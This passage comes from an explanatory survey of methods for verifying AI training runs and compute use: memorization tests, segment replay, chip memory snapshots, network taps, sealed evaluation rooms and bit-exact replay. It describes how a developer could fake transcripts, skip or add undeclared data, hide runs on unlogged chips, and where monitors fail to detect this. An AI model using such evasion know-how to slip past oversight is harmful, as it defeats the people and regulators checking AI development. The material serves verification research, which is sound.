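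The dataset must also be large enough that a computer can't quickly search every possible order of its documents. Ten documents have only about 3.6 million orders. The developer must save at least two checkpoints per epoch, because the memorization test can only place a document in a segment of training between two checkpoints. If a whole epoch were one segment, the test couldn't distinguish one order from another.

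The seed adds evidence of sequence to an ordinary commitment. A time-stamped root shows that a dataset existed by a certain date, but the developer could still have assembled it after training. If the recorded starting weights are derived from the dataset's own hashes, and the rest of the run follows from those weights, then the dataset existed before the first training step, even if nobody published anything at the time. The seed doesn't establish a calendar date or show that the developer used no other data during the run.

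The seed also does not hide the dataset. Anyone who guessed the exact dataset could test that guess by trying all 4.3 billion values of s_rand and comparing each result with s, which would take a little over an hour at a million hashes per second. Choi and colleagues did not need the seed to hide the data, because they assumed that the developer trusts the inspector with it. They pointed out that the inspector can recompute s from the hashes alone, and that a Merkle tree would let the developer reveal only the items it needs to. To keep the other items secret, the developer would have to salt each of them, as with any list of hashes.

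### The memorization test

To check faithfulness cheaply, Choi and colleagues used an effect that they believed nobody had documented before. A language model gets a loss on each text, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the text. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than it predicts similar texts it hasn't seen. Over the following segments the advantage fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measured it as

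```
M(d, W) = average loss of W on the validation set − loss of W on d
```

If the model has a loss of 3.20 on the average validation text and 3.15 on the document, M is 0.05. The inspector mostly uses the change in M between one checkpoint and the next:

```
jump(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))
```

If the developer trained on d between checkpoints i−1 and i, the jump should be unusually large between those two checkpoints. A fabricated checkpoint won't show the jump for the documents that supposedly produced it. The inspector can check this without doing any training, by running the two checkpoints on a sample of the documents. A 1% sample was usually enough.

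A single document is weak evidence because some texts are easier to memorize than others, so the inspector tests many. To check the data order, the inspector finds the median jump for documents from the whole dataset and counts how many documents from the declared segment lie above it. If the declared order were false, about half would lie above the median, and the probability of finding 65 or more out of 100 there would be less than 0.2%. The inspector can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs few documents from each.

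Choi and colleagues used a variant to find out whether the developer had skipped some of the data it declared. The inspector first finds a cutoff below which the lowest 10% of validation documents fall, measured by their jumps. The model never trained on these documents, so they show what an unused document looks like. It then computes

```
λ = share of declared documents below the cutoff
    / share of validation documents below the cutoff
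```

If the developer secretly skipped half of the segment, the skipped documents would behave like validation documents, so about 10% of them would fall below the cutoff. These make up 5% of the whole segment, and the documents the developer did use can only add to this share. λ should therefore be at least 5% divided by 10%, or one half. In general, λ is an upper limit on the fraction that the developer skipped. When it is close to zero, the inspector can be fairly confident that the model saw nearly all the declared data. A high value is a reason for a replay, but it does not prove that anything is missing.

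The limit depends on the skipped documents being a random sample of the segment, so it might not hold for a developer that skipped only documents of one kind. Because the inspector works with samples, λ can also be slightly below the true fraction, as Choi and colleagues mention in the version they presented at NeurIPS later in 2023.

### Replaying a segment

Choi and colleagues treated replay as the test that decides doubtful cases. The inspector starts from a checkpoint A, trains on the declared data of the segment, and gets a result R, which it compares with the next recorded checkpoint B:

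```
error = |R − B| / average of |R − A| and |B − A|
```

Dividing by the length of the segment lets the inspector compare early segments, where the weights move far, with late ones, where they barely move. If both the recorded and the replayed weights moved 10 units from A but ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The inspector rejects the segment if the error exceeds a tolerance, which it can set by replaying an honest segment several times and measuring how much the results vary.

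In the complete procedure, the inspector recomputes the seed and the starting weights and rejects the transcript if they don't match. The inspector also applies the memorization tests to every segment, and checks that the validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next and that no segment has moved the weights unusually far. The inspector then selects segments to replay, including those that look wrong and some chosen at random. The random selection guards against a developer that cheats in every segment, since no segment would then stand out from the others.

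Replay needs suitable hardware, which an inspector may not have if the developer trained on expensive or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggested that the inspector could instead ask the developer to retrain the segment and save checkpoints more often, then repeat the procedure on the new checkpoints until the remaining segments were short enough to replay.

### What the experiments detected

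The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Choi and colleagues trained it from scratch for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters (weights). Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, had published both the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

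In honest runs, the memorization effect appeared as expected, and a segment's documents had, on average, their highest M at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for its use on much larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low and each document changes the weights less. In late checkpoints, it was barely visible for the smallest Pythia model but still clear for the largest.

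Choi and colleagues then simulated several kinds of false transcript.

- Two runs spliced together. They switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped much further than in any honest segment, and the model showed no memory of the data from before the splice.
- Made-up checkpoints. They bridged the gap between two real checkpoints with weighted averages of the two, which turns one large jump into several small ones. With the right choice of averages the validation loss looked perfectly normal. The memorization test still exposed the false checkpoints, using 1% of the data.
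- Skipped data. They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. On GPT-2, λ clearly separated all three from an honest segment. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be useful on the smallest.
- Undeclared data. They added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code from GitHub. The memorization test found no difference in either case, because the inspector can only test documents that it knows about. The weights did move noticeably further in those segments, and replays ended clearly away from the recorded checkpoints.

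The new tests require about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The inspector computes four losses for each sampled position: two on the declared document, at the checkpoints before and after the segment, one on a validation document, and one on a random document from the rest of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so sampling 1% of positions gives 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%.

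The 1.3% figure excludes the replays, which take much more compute. In the GPT-2 run, each segment is one eighteenth of the training, or 5.6%, so an inspector who replays three uses about 17% of the training compute on top of the 1.3%. More frequent checkpoints make each replay shorter but require more storage. A Pythia run has 143 segments, so one replay takes 0.7% of the training compute.

### Small additions of undeclared data

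A regulator would probably care most about undeclared data, which the method is worst at detecting. An inspector can detect it only by replaying training or measuring the distance between checkpoints, and replaying the whole run is impractical.

If the developer adds data throughout the run, a few random replays are enough to detect it. Suppose it has tampered with 9 of the 18 segments, and replaying a tampered segment always exposes the tampering. Four random replays then have a 96% chance of including at least one of the nine, and use 22% as much compute as the original training. If it has tampered with only one segment, the same four replays have a 22% chance of including it. Otherwise, the inspector has to notice that the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a small addition won't move them that far.

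The amounts in the experiments were much larger than a single novel. Five percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, or some 190 long novels, so one such novel would make up less than 0.03% of the segment. Choi and colleagues also added about 3% more data to single segments of the smallest Pythia model's training, drawn from the same mixed collection as its declared training data, and replay still detected the addition. In the preprint, they concluded that replay detects "even small amounts" of added data. In the conference version, they say more cautiously that the weights move further when the addition is significant or comes from a different kind of data. They acknowledge in both versions that the method would miss a modest addition in a few segments.

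For this reason, Choi and colleagues wrote that their method could not yet detect copyright violations. It also couldn't detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer can plant a backdoor by training on very little data or by making a direct change to the weights that is too small to stand out. Choi and colleagues also named other possible frauds they had not tested, such as using a lower learning rate than declared so that undeclared data moves the weights less. They called the tests an "opening proposal" and invited others to break them.

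The evidence suggests that in 2023 an inspector with full access could have caught a developer that invented checkpoints or skipped a substantial part of its declared data, at least for models of this size. The inspector could probably have caught one that added a lot of undeclared data, but would probably have missed one that added a few books.

### Why the seed does not fit reinforcement learning

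Computing the seed requires the whole dataset before the first step of training. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, and the program adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. What the model writes at step 5,000 depends on its weights at that step, so nobody can hash it at step 0. Choi and colleagues stated that their protocol does not apply to such training, or to methods that train several models against one another.

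They did offer an extension for data that arrives in large instalments. The developer computes a new seed for each instalment and uses it to shuffle the items, then continues training from the existing weights. This still protects against tailored data, because the developer must fix all the items in an instalment before it can predict the weights for most of it. In reinforcement learning, an instalment may be as small as a single batch. The developer knows the current weights when it assembles the batch, and shuffling makes no difference if the program uses the whole batch for one update. The developer could therefore select or invent the model's attempts at a task so that training on them moved the weights where it wanted. It can record the attempts as they occur and commit to them, but this record lacks the protection that the seed gives to a fixed dataset.

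This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers of leading models have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Later work still used Choi and colleagues' tests as a reference point, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) listed segment replay and the memorization test among the ways to check a transcript, and *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a check based on the updates within a run, used the memorization test as a baseline. By 2026, newer methods replayed individual steps instead of segments of a thousand steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replay about 1% of all steps and confirm that the memorization test cannot reliably detect added data.

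## Compute logs, from chip snapshots in 2023 to network taps in 2026

A replay can show that a declared training run is consistent, but it can't show what else the developer's chips were doing. An inspector needs a compute log for that. But if the developer writes every entry, it can commit to a log that lists made-up work and omits real work.

Suppose a developer uses 90,000 of its 100,000 chips for a declared training run and the other 10,000 for a hidden one. Its log has one leaf for every chip and every hour, and it publishes a new Merkle root each day. It records the 10,000 chips as idle, or as doing routine work answering customers' questions. Every inclusion proof verifies, no chip appears twice and no hour is missing. Ten years later, the roots can still be used to prove what the developer logged and on which days, but not whether the entries were true.

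An inspector might expose the made-up work by asking for its inputs and outputs and replaying a sample. But a successful replay shows only that the job produces those outputs, not that these chips ran it in that hour. The hidden run is harder to find because it has no entry, so an inspector could open the entire log without learning of it.

Since 2023, researchers have tried to solve this by collecting evidence with a mechanism that the developer can't control. While the chips are working, the mechanism hashes either the contents of a chip's memory or the traffic on a cable. The inspector gets the hashes, and the developer keeps the underlying data. The developer must later explain the hashes, including any it would have preferred to leave out.

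### Snapshots of a chip's memory

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so training software divides the weights among many. Each chip holds a piece, called a shard, with millions or billions of values, and updates it at every training step. A chip's memory therefore always contains an up-to-date result of the training it is taking part in. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed using this shard as a fingerprint of the run:

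1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. The firmware copies the shard to the developer's own long-term storage.
3. It also hashes the shard and puts the hash where the developer can't change it. This can be permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.
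4. Months later, the inspector reads the hash and asks the developer for the shard and for the transcript of the run that produced it.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would slow training more, since the chips in a training run work in sync and pausing one can delay all the others. The hash needs no salt as long as the weights are secret, because nobody can guess millions of values.

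In the example above, about 95% of the 10,000 chips in the hidden run would take at least one snapshot within a month. The log would list those chips as idle, but each would hold the hash of a shard, and the developer would have to explain where the shard came from.

### Explaining a snapshot

The inspector can't learn anything about the rest of the model from the hash of one shard, not even how many other shards there were. Shavit therefore requires a training transcript for every snapshot that the inspector finds. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript and later brings the transcript itself to a "trusted cluster", a small group of isolated computers that both sides trust. These computers check the transcript against its hashes, replay parts of the training, and confirm that the run leads to weights that contain the shard. They can then test whether the run followed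 the rules, for instance on its size, the kind of data it used or the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. The inspector learns the results without seeing the data or the weights.

The scheme works only if a false transcript is hard to invent. Even if each value is rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million values has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, and the run's data, settings and random seed almost entirely determine the actual contents. Shavit considered it plausible that a developer could not find a second convincing transcript leading to the same shard, but had no proof. The tests that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published later in 2023 were a first attempt to address this problem.

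The chip's firmware could also log a hash of the settings and the data in their planned order before training starts. Since this hash precedes every snapshot, the developer must have fixed its data before it knew which weights a snapshot would capture. Like the seed that Choi and colleagues compute from the dataset, this method doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

Developers would have to keep transcripts of small experiments as well as large runs, because without a transcript an inspector can't tell which kind of run a single shard came from.

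### How many chips to inspect

In principle chips could report their hashes remotely. Shavit expected that a state or a determined company could break into chips in its own possession, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check that the serial number is the one they asked for, read the hashes, and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips they need to examine is

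```
s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) ] · (Tm / T)
```

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period,
- p is the desired probability of catching the run,
- H is the size of the run, in arithmetic operations,
- a is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day,
- T is the length of the run in days,
- C is the number of chips the developer owns,
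- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and
- Tm is the length of an inspection period in days.

H divided by a gives the chip-days that the run needs. Dividing by T gives the number of chips, and dividing that by C gives their share of all the chips the developer owns. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot within a period. Multiplying this chance by the share of chips gives the chance that one random inspection finds evidence. The two logarithms come from the standard sampling rule, solved for the number of inspections, and Tm/T divides those inspections among the periods in the run.

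A developer that owns 100,000 chips might do a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 10^25. Shavit assumes the chips are Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, each running at its full speed of 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day.

1. The run needs 9.9 × 10^24 / 8.64 × 10^19, or about 115,000 chip-days. Over a year, that is 314 chips.
2. These 314 chips are 0.314% of the developer's 100,000.
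3. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days.
4. A random inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of 0.314% × 95%, or 0.298%.
5. For a 90% chance of success, the inspector needs log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298), or 771 inspections over the year. That is about 63 every 30 days.

Shavit's table gives the same total of 771. Its caption puts T at 30 days, but that total follows from a one-year run with 30-day inspection periods.

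The inspector has to examine fewer than 1% of the chips in a year, and larger runs take fewer inspections to find. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations takes 60 inspections, while a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300. The number also grows in proportion to the developer's stock of chips. Shavit estimated that detecting runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

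The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. If a rule allows runs of up to H operations, a snapshot from the first H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The 771 inspections are enough to catch a developer that continues for another H operations. To catch a run that exceeds 10^25 operations by less than that, the inspector can put half the limit into the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,540.

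### Trusting the chips and finding them

All of this assumes that the firmware takes snapshots correctly. Shavit's chips would run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, which would sign only versions that take snapshots. The chips would also have to reject older versions signed before this rule existed. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of the memory. Shavit suggested logging the program as well, so that an inspector could work out the location afterwards. There was no comparable solution for chips that do other work, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell training from other computation, some chips would have to be exempt, and a training run hidden on them would leave no hash. The guarantee would therefore cover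 only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are pessimistic about the security of current chips. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. When rival states are involved, one of them may also distrust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

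*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers having a separate secure processor beside each AI chip take the snapshots instead. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

The inspector also needs a complete list of chips, because a random sample from an incomplete list can never include the missing ones. Shavit proposed an international directory that records each chip's owner, from the factory through every resale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips, so a consortium of governments could count them as they were made. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the security features that snapshots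 require.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so even centres with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring. Inspectors could start at once by counting chips in declared centres and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the state has to let inspectors in.

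### Recording traffic instead of memory

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Snapshots belong to the first, which uses security features inside the AI chips. The next two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The chip layer gives the clearest view of what a chip computes, but it relies on the same chip to do the work and to report it accurately. A separate device provides less information, but its makers can design it for security alone, and the developer can add it to chips it already owns.

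The most developed plan for such devices is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile states each expect the other to attack the equipment. Network taps are ordinary technology. The German stock exchange company Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp traffic on its trading network.

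Suppose a customer sends a question to a model and receives a reply. Both pass through a monitored cable, mixed with logins, file transfers and other customers' questions.

1. The tap reads everything on the cable, divides it into groups of packets (the small units in which networks send data) and hashes the contents of each group.
2. It signs the hashes and sends only these to the inspector, over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the developer an identical copy.
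3. Both sides note when each hash arrives and store it. The tap doesn't send its own time-stamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
4. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, it knows that the tap has not sent the inspector anything else.
5. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it exactly.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for a tap at the outer boundary of a data centre. The tap sits just inside the point where internet encryption ends, so that it can hash unencrypted data. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version, and the developer must keep the keys with the records.

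Unlike snapshots, this design does not require the inspector and the developer to trust the same processor. The inspector relies on its own hashing device, and the developer relies on its own check of what that device sends. Both have to trust only simple optical parts such as the splitter. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

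Because some groups of packets may hold only short, predictable messages, the tap would also need a salt that the developer knows and the inspector doesn't.

Taps make it much harder for a developer to invent or omit log entries for traffic that crossed the cable. An invented reply would have no matching hash, and the inspector can ask about any hash whose entry is missing. But a hidden job that runs entirely inside the monitored area produces no hash until data leaves it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the boundary does not directly prevent secret work, and aim instead to stop the developer from getting the results out. Guards and inspections also have to ensure that there is no second cable.

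### The manifest

The tap cuts the stream wherever a group of packets ends. One hash may cover the end of a file, part of a login session and the beginning of a customer's question, while the reply to that question is spread over the next twenty hashes. An inspector who picked a hash at random and asked for the data behind it would usually get a fragment. The inspector could instead ask for stretches long enough to contain whole files, but couldn't tell from the hashes what kind of files to expect, or even whether they were text or program code.

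A tap could also identify files in the traffic and hash each one separately. Cankaya advises against this because software that interprets traffic is complicated and gives an attacker more to exploit. The tap should be a fixed circuit that interprets as little as possible.

The developer therefore supplies a manifest, a list that matches each interval of hashes to a file. An entry might state that the traffic between two given times contains a certain file, which is the reply to a certain request. Cankaya suggests that the developer keep two versions. The public one uses general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that the inspector can choose what kind of record to examine. The private one contains the text itself and numerical evidence of how the model produced it, and stays in the data centre until a check requires it.

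The manifest is again a log that the developer writes, but each entry now refers to hashes that the inspector already holds. When the developer opens an interval, the inspector can check whether its traffic contains the file that the manifest describes. Random openings can therefore limit the share of false entries by the usual sampling rule, provided that the developer commits to the private manifest before the inspector chooses the intervals.

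### Opening an interval in a sealed room

The inspector never sees the traffic. When it challenges an interval, the developer sends the data into a closed evaluation room inside its own data centre, perhaps no larger than three server racks. In Cankaya's preferred version, the room contains at least three separate sets of computers from different suppliers. The developer trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each set receives the same data and does the same work:

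1. It hashes the traffic and compares the result with the hashes that the tap recorded.
2. It reassembles the files and checks them against the manifest.
3. It repeats the declared computation to see whether the same output appears, which requires an exact replay.
4. It checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether the developer had permission to run that model.

A verdict leaves the room only if the computers produce the same result, and both sides see it at the same time. If everything is in order, the verdict may contain only the hashes the inspector asked about.

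Traffic that is missing or doesn't match its hash counts as a failure by the developer. If the traffic matches but the replay gives a different output, the developer may have lied about the computation, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree, the only information that leaves the room is that they disagree. The last two cases lead to an investigation.

Cankaya leaves open how such an investigation would work, and this could decide whether the system deters anyone. A mismatched hash doesn't show whether the cause was fraud or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If developers can blame every failure on the equipment, the inspector's evidence proves little, but if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to measure how often systems fail when no one is cheating, and the two sides to agree in advance on how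 to investigate a mismatch.

### Why training is harder to tap than inference

Network taps work well for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. A group of a few hundred chips can hold the whole model and exchange all intermediate results internally, so the traffic crossing the group's boundary is mostly questions and answers, along with some files and control messages. The volume is modest, and the most important part is readable text.

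After each training batch, all the chips must combine their proposed changes to the weights, and a large run may involve the entire cluster. An inspector can draw the boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the fast internal networks the chips use to exchange these changes and save checkpoints.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that a busy chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and that sending each token takes about 200 bytes, including packaging, so an inference cluster of 200,000 chips would send about 80 gigabytes a second to the outside world. Baker and colleagues estimate traffic of around 100 gigabytes a second at a single tap between servers, and a terabyte or more a second between individual chips. Storing all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive at each tap every ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to record a random sample.

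The internal traffic is also harder to interpret. It consists of long arrays of numbers that mean little unless the inspector knows which model, data and step they belong to. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet solved the problem of confirming from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Delays also matter more on these networks, which rules out equipment that holds up the data to examine it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps on the internal networks about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion centre, that is less than $1 million for the boundary taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones.

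A boundary around the whole training cluster is cheaper but records much less. The hashes would commit the developer to the training data that went in and the weights that came out, but they wouldn't show the steps between, so the inspector would need the developer's transcript to connect the two. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data inside the cluster, so that data might never cross the cable.

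### Accounting for the remaining hours

Neither snapshots nor taps capture all activity, so both surveys add a check on total chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that each data centre keep a registry of its chips' activities. Inspectors would confirm parts of it, for instance by replaying some declared work, and the developer would then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They would support it with power meters and other sensors, which might show that the chips used more electricity than the declared work needed or took suspiciously long to finish it.

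The accounts have to be precise. A developer with 100,000 chips has three million chip-days in a month. If the inspector can confirm 95% of them, 150,000 remain unconfirmed, which is more than the 115,000 that Shavit's example run of 10^25 operations would need on perfectly efficient chips. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices leave significant margins of error, and consider the devices most useful where a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm. They add that this becomes less true over time, as developers get more chips and need less computation for the same result.

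Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that makes some of this accounting unnecessary. Inspectors could allow chips reserved for inference to have fast connections within groups of, say, 128 but only very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers, because text needs little bandwidth, but they could not exchange updates fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the developer's code. This method provides no record of the training runs that a developer is allowed to carry out.

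### Hardware tests so far

Engineers have tested very little of this on real equipment. Cankaya and colleagues ran their tap design only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have built devices that process traffic at that speed, but say their own design still needs testing. They expect a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server to answer requests, one tap and one server to check the hashes.

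Cankaya's working paper reports early experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company, on wiping a machine's memory. The inspector fills the memory with random data and asks for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them all correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knew of nobody who had measured that difference from a device on the network. Amodo is also studying whether a splitter leaves enough light for the fastest cables inside a data centre to keep working. The answer will largely determine whether inspectors can tap training traffic soon and at a realistic cost.

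## Making a replay match the recorded hash, 2024 to 2026

The sealed room in Cankaya's plan works only if a replay reproduces the original output exactly, as does any check that compares a replayed checkpoint with a committed hash. But Jia and colleagues found that honest replays usually differ slightly from the original, so their hashes don't match. An inspector can't tell from two different hashes whether one weight differs in its last digit or the developer trained another model.

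### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers in AI models in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of this rounding with three numbers in a 16-bit format: a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1.

```
(a + b) + c  =  0 + 1            =  1
a + (b + c)  =  65,504 − 65,504  =  0
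```

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. But at that size the format can represent only multiples of 32, so the sum rounds back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms, which a chip divides among many small processors. Several things affect the order in which it adds them:

- The chip design. Nvidia's AI chips multiply matrices in circuits called Tensor Cores, whose order of addition is part of the hardware. Badash and colleagues found that chips of the Ampere generation add eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The later Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit. In one sum of four products, an L40S chip returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.002, the correct answer.
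- The software libraries. A library contains several routines for the same operation and picks one to suit the size of the matrices, so processing more texts at once can change the order. Updates matter too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.
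- Races between processors. Some routines let many processors add their results to the same place in memory as soon as they finish. The order then depends on small delays, and the same program on the same chip can give a different sum each time.
- Communication between chips. After each batch, the chips in a training run add up their gradients, which are the changes that the batch calls for in each weight. The order depends on the method the communication library chooses and on how many chips take part.

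Cankaya stresses that races are the only cause that can make the same type of chip give different bits when it runs the same software on the same input.

### Forcing exact repetition

A developer can remove the race conditions and fix every choice the libraries would otherwise make. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100 chips in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Fixing the choice of matrix routines slowed the run by about 0.8%, and fixing how the chips communicate had almost no effect on speed.

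Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In its backward pass, which computes the gradients, hundreds of processors contribute to the same sums. They normally add their contributions as they finish, but deterministic software makes them add in a fixed order, so some have to wait. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced the backward pass's speed by up to 37.9%.

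Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by reordering the work. Suppose four processors contribute to four blocks of sums. Processor 0 works through blocks 0, 1, 2 and 3, processor 1 through blocks 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the other two start at blocks 2 and 3. No two processors reach the same block at once, so each can add its contribution in the prescribed order without waiting. This schedule and two related ones made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the earlier deterministic version. If the largest loss of speed and the largest gain occurred in the same case, deterministic attention would run at about 80% of the ordinary speed. A complete layer of the model, including the forward pass, ran about 5% faster on average.

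Large training runs are also harder to replay exactly. In the test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each chip stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest when it needed them. Developers of large models often combine this method with tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among the chips in a server. Those chips must add up their partial results in every layer. In benchmarks, the fast way of adding them was not repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the two repeatable alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

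Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, in a whole run, the smaller loss could add 6% to 10% to each step, or very little if the chips can compute something else while they wait. They have not measured which is right. They propose a special routine for eight chips with a fixed order of addition, which might avoid the loss. Until someone tests that routine, their estimate that determinism would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million in a $100 million run is based on percentages from eight chips and a model about one sixtieth the size.

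Large developers also appear to accept the overhead of repeatable runs for their own reasons, since such runs help engineers find out why training failed. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, report a similar speed-up from their schedules in training on thousands of chips. Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes deterministic routines for its V4 model and says they add minimal overhead.

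Even deterministic software can't prevent hardware errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. If that run had 100,000 steps and each error spoiled one of them, an inspector who replayed 300 random steps would have a 26% to 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch caused by a hardware error. Distinguishing such errors from tampering is still an open problem.

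### Logging the rounding

Deterministic software gives repeatable results on one type of chip, but an inspector may have a different type from the one used in the original training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical models, but models from different types had different weights, and their accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

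One solution is to train in 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips begin in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when two nearly equal values lie on either side of the midpoint between adjacent 32-bit numbers. If the rounding were to whole numbers, for example, the developer's chip might compute 7.4999, which rounds to 7, and the inspector's 7.5001, which rounds to 8. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded. The inspector reads "down" in the log and also rounds to 7.

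Copying every rounding direction from the developer's log would create new errors. If the developer computes 6.9999 and rounds up to 7, an inspector who computes 7.0001 and copies "up" gets 8. For values this close to a whole number, the developer logs "ignore" and the inspector rounds normally. Each entry is therefore "up", "down" or "ignore". Five entries have 3^5, or 243, combinations, so they fit into one byte, which can hold 256 values.

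With this log, every pairing of the three chip types produced identical weights for both the image classifier and GPT-2. In the prototype, training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the inspector 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

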